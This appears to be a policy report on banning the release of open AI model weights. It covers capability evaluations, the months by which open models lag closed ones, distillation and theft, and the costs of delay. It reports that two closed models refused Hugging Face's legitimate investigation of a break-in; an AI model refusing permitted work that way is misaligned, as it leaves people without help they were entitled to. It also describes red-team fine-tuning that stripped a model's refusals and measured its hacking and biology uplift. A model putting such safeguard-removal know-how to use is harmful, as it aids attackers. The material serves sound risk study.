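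AI that finds software flaws does best, because defenders can use it directly and fixes are quick to write. Kapoor and colleagues judged its marginal risk to be low in 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. By autumn 2026 attackers were using cheap open models, though mainly against old weaknesses. Defenders who could get access to the best closed models, and afford the staff to act on what the models found, still had an advantage.

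A release ban is therefore easiest to justify for AI that gives substantial help with pathogens. For AI that finds software flaws, the test supports giving defenders a head start rather than permanent secrecy. For nuclear weapons, controlling the material matters more than hiding the design.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Applying the test to an AI model requires finding out what the model can do. Developers used to report how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but this reveals little when anyone can remove the refusals. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers acted as attackers and made the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

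OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert material, which included laboratory protocols containing errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. It trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles.

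They compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

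The extra training made little difference in hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

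Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, and OpenAI published the model. The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, but it probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. They also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They warned that small increases in capability could add up to a dangerous level without any one release standing out, and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

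### What newer tests have added

Governments now test some open-weight models before anyone can download them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test that the British and US institutes ran in the days before Moonshot published the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it to and gave it access.

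Kimi K3 still had clear limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither open model achieved a full exploit in a separate set of 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20. The simulated network also had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Even so, the gpt-oss result from a year earlier no longer describes what open models can do.

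Another way to express marginal risk is to find the closed model that an open one matches. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US institute CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. Customers of closed services had therefore had such abilities for roughly four to six months. An open model can still add risk when a closed one matches its abilities, because the closed model's owner can watch for misuse and shut it down.

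In biology, outside testers now examine models with different layers of safeguards removed. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied one version of its new closed model with no biological safeguards and another with only the external filters switched off. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening, so the model's own training provided little protection. OpenAI corrected this before launch. An open-weight model would have had no external filters to make up for such a gap.

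Other tests measure practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. Success in a simulation does not prove the model could do the same with real equipment, but such tests address the obstacle NTIA was relying on in 2024.

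Testers have also checked whether safeguards survive tampering. In UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), researchers removed dangerous material from the training data of protein models. The models became worse at dangerous tasks and stayed good at others, but further training could undo the protection.

These tests are all better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

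### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, published a procedure for deciding whether to release weights. In it, Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. To judge how close a model is to these lines, they consider four dimensions:

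- deployment environment (E): where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight
- threat source (T): who or what could cause harm with it, including by accident
- enabling capability (C): what the model can do that makes the harm possible
- societal resilience (R): how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it

A release is too dangerous when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous for one society but acceptable for a better prepared one.

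Tse and colleagues want stricter triggers, set at lower warning scores, for open weights because publishing weights makes three of the four dimensions worse. A developer has to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, whereas it can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. People can also run an open model anywhere, without oversight. And anyone can obtain it, including people who can't remove the safeguards themselves but can download a version from which a skilled team has removed them.

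The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stagger the release of a yellow one, and must delay releasing a red one. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its service, and only then published the weights.

The framework covers the right questions but leaves a lot to judgement. It has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two developers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions. A law would need a more exact trigger. Resilience is especially awkward to assess because released weights reach every country at once, so the level that matters may be that of the least prepared country. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI systems, because Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

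### Does wide access favour defenders?

Much of the public argument is about whether open release improves society's defences faster than it helps attackers. In July, Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies could. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

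Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where he fears a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID vaccines. The first vaccine won approval within a year, but making and giving out enough doses took much longer, and an epidemic would spread in the meantime. Amodei called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights.

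The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the letter's argument about attackers and defenders concerns hacking and does not mention biology. The companies have a good case on hacking. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in when other models would not help. Amodei has a good case on biology, where defenders can't simply run the attacker's model and send out a fix. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since many signatories sell or build on open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

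For hacking, records of real attacks could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would need to know which AI models attackers used, how soon after a release they exploited new flaws, and how soon users installed the fixes. A few bad months would not show that attackers have a lasting advantage, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers may gain first even if defenders win in the end. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage in the short term, but this is only a forecast.

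Nobody should wait for biological attacks before judging whether a technology is unsafe to release. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen. Later events could prove them wrong, but some of that evidence would arrive only after people had died. It is safer to run controlled trials, in which researchers give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at harmless laboratory work. Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether a model is safe, but testing a model measures only how much it helps attackers. Governments would also have to run drills to find out how quickly they could detect a new disease, develop a vaccine and distribute it. If novices with the model could do the laboratory work in months and the drills showed that protection would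 take years, wide access would favour attackers.

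## How long a capability stays in the laboratory that invented it

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, while developers of open-weight AI models have recently taken two to ten months to match the best closed models, depending on who measures the gap and how. Anyone planning a release ban needs to know the lag for AI models, because it is roughly the time between the first sign that a capability exists and its public release for download.

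### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well and counting the days between the two releases. The scores come from an index designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

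By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag at release matters more for a ban, because it is the time a government would have had in which to act.

### The British study of July 2026

In July 2026, Britain's AISI published the fullest study of the lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, in two ways.

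First, AISI set them 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind.

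Second, AISI had the models attack simulated company networks. The main one has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

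AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A criminal may therefore get better value from an open-weight model even if it fails more often.

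AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it had few networks to test on. The networks had no defenders, and when a model got stuck, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, so the study could not show how quickly open-weight models would match those jumps.

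### Later tests

Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, gave a first indication of how far open models lag behind closed ones. It completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI did not state Kimi K3's lag in months. The length of the lag depends partly on whether a capability counts as matched when an open model first succeeds or when it succeeds reliably.

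Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.AI considered the model so good at hacking that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

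Defenders with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. They show that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but not that it does so equally well. Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Six to seven months before the release of its weights was about February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

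AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gave a clearer answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better protected networks, although neither could complete the hardest one. The lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before publishing the model. This may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker than it would otherwise have been, but it still matched a closed model to which Anthropic restricts access.

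### Why the figures differ

Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI also has a general index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research made the same comparison for hacking tasks.

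| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 5 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Several | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 |
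| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Several | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Barry's and Raschka's figures differ partly because Raschka's covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet out when Barry wrote. Raschka also compares it only with closed models that the public can use. The subject tested also affects the gap, but not always in the same direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking.

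Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident.

Estimates also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches models as Raschka does and shows the lag falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half by June 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less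 than a year. AISI's December result gives no sign of open models catching up in hacking, where 4 to 7 months remains a reasonable estimate of the lag.

### What the figures leave out

All these measurements start when a closed model is released or announced, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then, as Raschka acknowledges. None of these comparisons includes, for example, the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never released it. The time from invention to open release is therefore longer than the measured lag. The extra time would help a government that knew about the invention, but a government without access to the laboratory learns of the capability only when the developer reveals it.

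There is much less evidence about biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either field. One test of one model is not enough to estimate a lag, and AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other subjects, so legislators worried about pathogens have no reliable estimate to plan with.

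The lag also ends before everyone can use the capability. Few people own hardware that can run Kimi K3, though many can rent it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A capability may therefore reach companies and well-funded criminals after about six months, and people with a good home computer some months later.

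### How a capability spreads

Other developers can train a similar model independently. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for Z.AI's success is that the company is very good at its work, having developed GLM models since 2021. Z.AI can also improve its models quickly. It announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI said that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the shorter training that follows the main run. A rival may therefore already have most of what it needs when a new capability appears.

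**Distillation.** A developer can also send a stronger model many requests and train its own model to produce similar answers. In March 2023 Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small version of Meta's Llama into a passable chatbot called Alpaca, for less than $600. Distillation requires only access to the stronger model, not its weights, so a release ban that lets companies sell access does not prevent it.

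Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation shortens the lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.AI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

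Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits Z.AI's long record better, but both could be true of different companies. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker than American models at building exploits. That would make sense if safeguards had stopped the American models from producing the examples Kimi K3 needed to learn from.

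**Theft.** A thief who copies the weights faces no lag. Kimi K3's weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in a little over six hours. A laboratory that limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the theft to 26 days and have a better chance of noticing it. A spy agency would probably keep the weights to itself, so its theft might never show up in the measured lag.

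**Leaks.** In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of a model that Mistral had shared with early customers. Neither leak involved the strongest model of its day, so neither released a new capability. But they show a risk in plans to give weights to vetted organisations, because each organisation that receives a copy adds another possible source of leaks.

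### Falling training costs

Even if a government stopped distillation, theft and leaks, the lag would not grow indefinitely, because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Better training methods need less computing power, and new chips provide more of it for the same money.

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of what the first developer spent can afford the same capability after log *k* / log *f* years. If the first model cost $400 million and a rival has $100 million, the rival waits a year when costs fall fourfold annually, but only about seven months when they fall tenfold. A group with $400,000 would wait about five years at the fourfold rate and three at the tenfold rate.

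These are only examples, and real developers differ in skill as well as money. But the examples show why a ban on releasing one model helps only for a limited time. Each year more organisations could build an equivalent model from scratch, and some may be willing to break the law. Export controls on chips work against this by making computing power more expensive or harder to get.

### Counting back from the release

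Let *T* be the number of months from a bill's introduction until the law takes effect, and *L* the number of months from a closed model's appearance until the first matching open-weight model is ready. A release ban must be in force by the time the open-weight model is ready, so the bill must be introduced *T* − *L* months before the closed model appears. If *T* is 24 and *L* is 4 to 7, that is 17 to 20 months before the invention, assuming the developer reveals the model as soon as it has it. If the developer keeps the model to itself for two months first, the bill must be introduced 15 to 18 months before the invention.

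The European Union's AI Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, about 51 months later. California was faster with SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that the same senator introduced in February 2024, so the whole effort took about 23 months. Regulators can be faster still. China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and put them into force that August.

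None of these laws bans open release, but their timetables suggest how much time a ban might need. The last column applies those timetables to GLM-5.3, whose weights were due for release at the end of August 2026.

| Timetable | Months from proposal to effect | Latest start, relative to the closed model | Latest start to stop GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed law | 24 | 17 to 20 months before | August 2024 |
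| EU AI Act | 51 | 44 to 47 months before | May 2022 |
| California's SB 53 | 12 | 5 to 8 months before | August 2025 |
| China's rules on generative AI | 4 | 0 to 3 months after | April 2026 |

Legislators working at the EU's pace would have had to start six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At California's pace, they would have had to start in August 2025. That month, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss could not break into any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, so the best available test would have been evidence against a proposal to ban open-weight hacking models.

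The same problem would arise with the next capability. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task a model can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that continues, when a legislature starts work 17 to 20 months before a dangerous capability arrives, the models of the day will handle only tasks about an eighth to an eleventh as long as the ones it is worried about.

The lag gives no extra time for a development ban, so the bill must start the full 12, 24 or 51 months before the invention.

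In this calculation, the exact lag matters less than the speed of the legislature. If legislation takes 24 months, cutting the lag from six months to three makes the latest start three months earlier, while halving the legislative time makes it twelve months later. A law already in force that applies only after a test result would save even more time, because only the testing and the order would have to fit within the lag. UK AISI and CAISI did a preliminary test of Kimi K3 in the ten days before its weights came out.

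All of this assumes that the law binds whoever publishes first. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. The United States would have had almost six months to ban its release. But by then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had been available to download for nearly four weeks.

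## Whom a ban delays and what it costs

A ban on releasing a model's weights delays everyone who would have downloaded them, and most of those people are not attackers. Some attackers can steal the weights or buy access to a hosted model from an illegal reseller, so a ban may delay them less than it delays the people they attack. Anyone designing a ban needs to know how much open weights are worth to lawful users, and how long lawful users and attackers would each have to wait for something equally good.

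### What people do with open weights

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data private, and no outside company can refuse its requests. Both advantages mattered when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, which also kept the evidence away from outside model providers (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

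A local model also responds faster and keeps working when the internet connection fails. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre. People who have the weights can adapt a model to needs its developer ignored. Developers from minority-language groups, for example, fine-tune open-weight models on text in their own language, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Researchers use the weights to study how a model works inside, which they cannot do from its answers alone.

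How much of this a release ban would take away depends on which models it covers. A model on a drone has to be small, so a ban on the most capable models would not affect it, and people could keep every model they had already downloaded. The loss is the difference between the banned model and the best one still available, which would be small at first and grow as hosted models improved. Developers could offset part of this loss by letting customers fine-tune hosted models and giving researchers closer access, but both groups would still need the developer's permission.

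### The industry letter

The first version of the 24 July 2026 open letter on open weights had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nvidia's copy. Microsoft's copy of a later version lists about 270, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX as new signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories also make an economic case. A start-up or university can build on a finished model instead of paying to train one. A business can use cheap, specialised models for routine work and pay for the best closed model only for problems that require it. Because many companies can host and adapt the same weights, they compete on price, and so do the makers of chips and applications. Customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. The signatories ask the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions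 on open models" that would weaken competition or push development abroad.

Most of them would profit from this. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on open models. Commey explains how such interests can lead a company to publish too much. Open release can win users, set a technical standard and undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A company that sells access may instead restrict its models more than is good for society, because keeping them closed earns subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

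Even Dario Amodei, who heads a closed-model company, agreed in Anthropic's reply to the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei also opposed a measure, reportedly under consideration by some US officials, to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the measure would protect US developers from competition without stopping an attack. Such a ban would delay only the law-abiding. He preferred to keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Those measures would slow some attackers, but also the Chinese companies that supply many of the best open models, so lawful users would still bear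 some of the burden.

### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to restrictions for a different reason. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a proposal to license developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it.

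The developer's own staff would still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they would have a great advantage over everyone else, which they could widen by using the model to build a better one. Howard expects rivals to respond with theft, bribery and blackmail, or by training their own models. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies that have the models and seats on the boards that license them. He fears that some of these groups could become more powerful than any state.

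Part of this happened in 2026 without a release ban. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, and OpenAI used a research model internally that nobody outside could buy. A ban would make such gaps in access last longer, because no open-weight model could lawfully close them. But open release does less to equalise power than Howard hoped. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which companies and governments can obtain but most individuals cannot.

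Howard would regulate how people use AI rather than who may develop it. He would hold users liable for the harm they do and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. This works well for harms that a court can punish and a victim can recover from, but badly against an attacker who expects to die or whose weapon spreads on its own.

Howard's argument about companies is strongest against a release ban, which leaves the full model with its maker. If everyone obeyed a development ban, nobody would have the model. But Howard thinks governments could enforce limits on training only by monitoring computers, including people's own, and that this would concentrate power in the state instead.

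### Countries without frontier models of their own

Most countries cannot train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions, or groups of data centres that rent out computing power, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights let other countries skip training they cannot afford and run smaller models on ordinary servers.

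Many governments have built language models from existing open-weight ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, compiled for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The index lists 50 government-backed language-model projects, 40 of which disclose how they build their models. Seventeen of those 40 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four do both. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 recorded uses of a base model, more than any other family. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Greece and Chile all have models built on Llama.

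A release ban would affect these countries as publishers of models as well as users. Of the 50 projects, 43 have released weights or announced that they will. Few of their models are likely to be near the frontier, so a ban with a high threshold would not cover most of these releases. It would still cut off the supply of better models for the projects to build on.

This supply increasingly comes from China. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reported that nearly half of the models South Korean developers released in 2026 built on Chinese technology, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reported that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Zhang writes for the Chinese state newspaper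 Global Times but cites figures from Hugging Face. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one organisation can download the same files many times, but Qwen's lead is large.

So an American release ban would leave other countries with Chinese models rather than none. Open weights also give these countries less independence than they may seem to. The think tank CFG warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which then needed years to regain its bargaining position.

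The suppliers can also stop publishing. Chavez reports that Meta judged a new model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly including a ban on publishing them. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. Washington or Beijing may be able to deny a country later models, but the country can keep using those it has already downloaded.

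Gomes argues that restrictions can also make AI use harder to see, because people who lose lawful access may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a ban on weights, or whether more people would evade it than obey.

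Gomes expects more people to stay within the rules if the government offers them something in exchange, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. The price of renting a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. A subsidy can make up for the cost of a ban but not for the lost independence, because a country that rents AI still sends its data abroad and can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

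### Commey's model of delay

R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one company's model controls a capability or only determines "who can use it easily". Commey models this question mathematically.

Suppose a laboratory has finished a model useful for both attack and defence. Three groups want to use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, so they depend mainly on public release. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and include companies, volunteers and public bodies, many of them short of money.

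Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory hosts the model and keeps the weights.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the laboratory publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes at once with almost no safeguards.

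If the laboratory withholds the weights, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long the group has searched. A single rate, λ, therefore describes each group's wait, which averages 1/λ years. Rates for independent routes add, so a group that can steal weights, distil a hosted model or wait for a foreign release has a higher rate than one with a single route.

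At the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 12.6 months on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

The next step is to add up the time each group has the capability, counting later access for less than earlier access. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group's discounted access is

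*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Adversaries' access comes to 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and defenders' to 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Anyone who had the model from the first day would get 1 / 0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding the model therefore reduces adversaries' access by about 27% and defenders' by about 33%.

*A* always rises with λ, so withholding gives the side that finds substitutes faster, whether adversaries or defenders, an advantage in access.

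Release is not always better when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders. With the baseline values, publishing at once raises the average capability of adversaries one year later by about 0.43 units and that of defenders by about 0.47, but opportunistic attackers, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute, gain nearly the full benefit of the model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more than defenders from publication, because the model is five times as useful to them.

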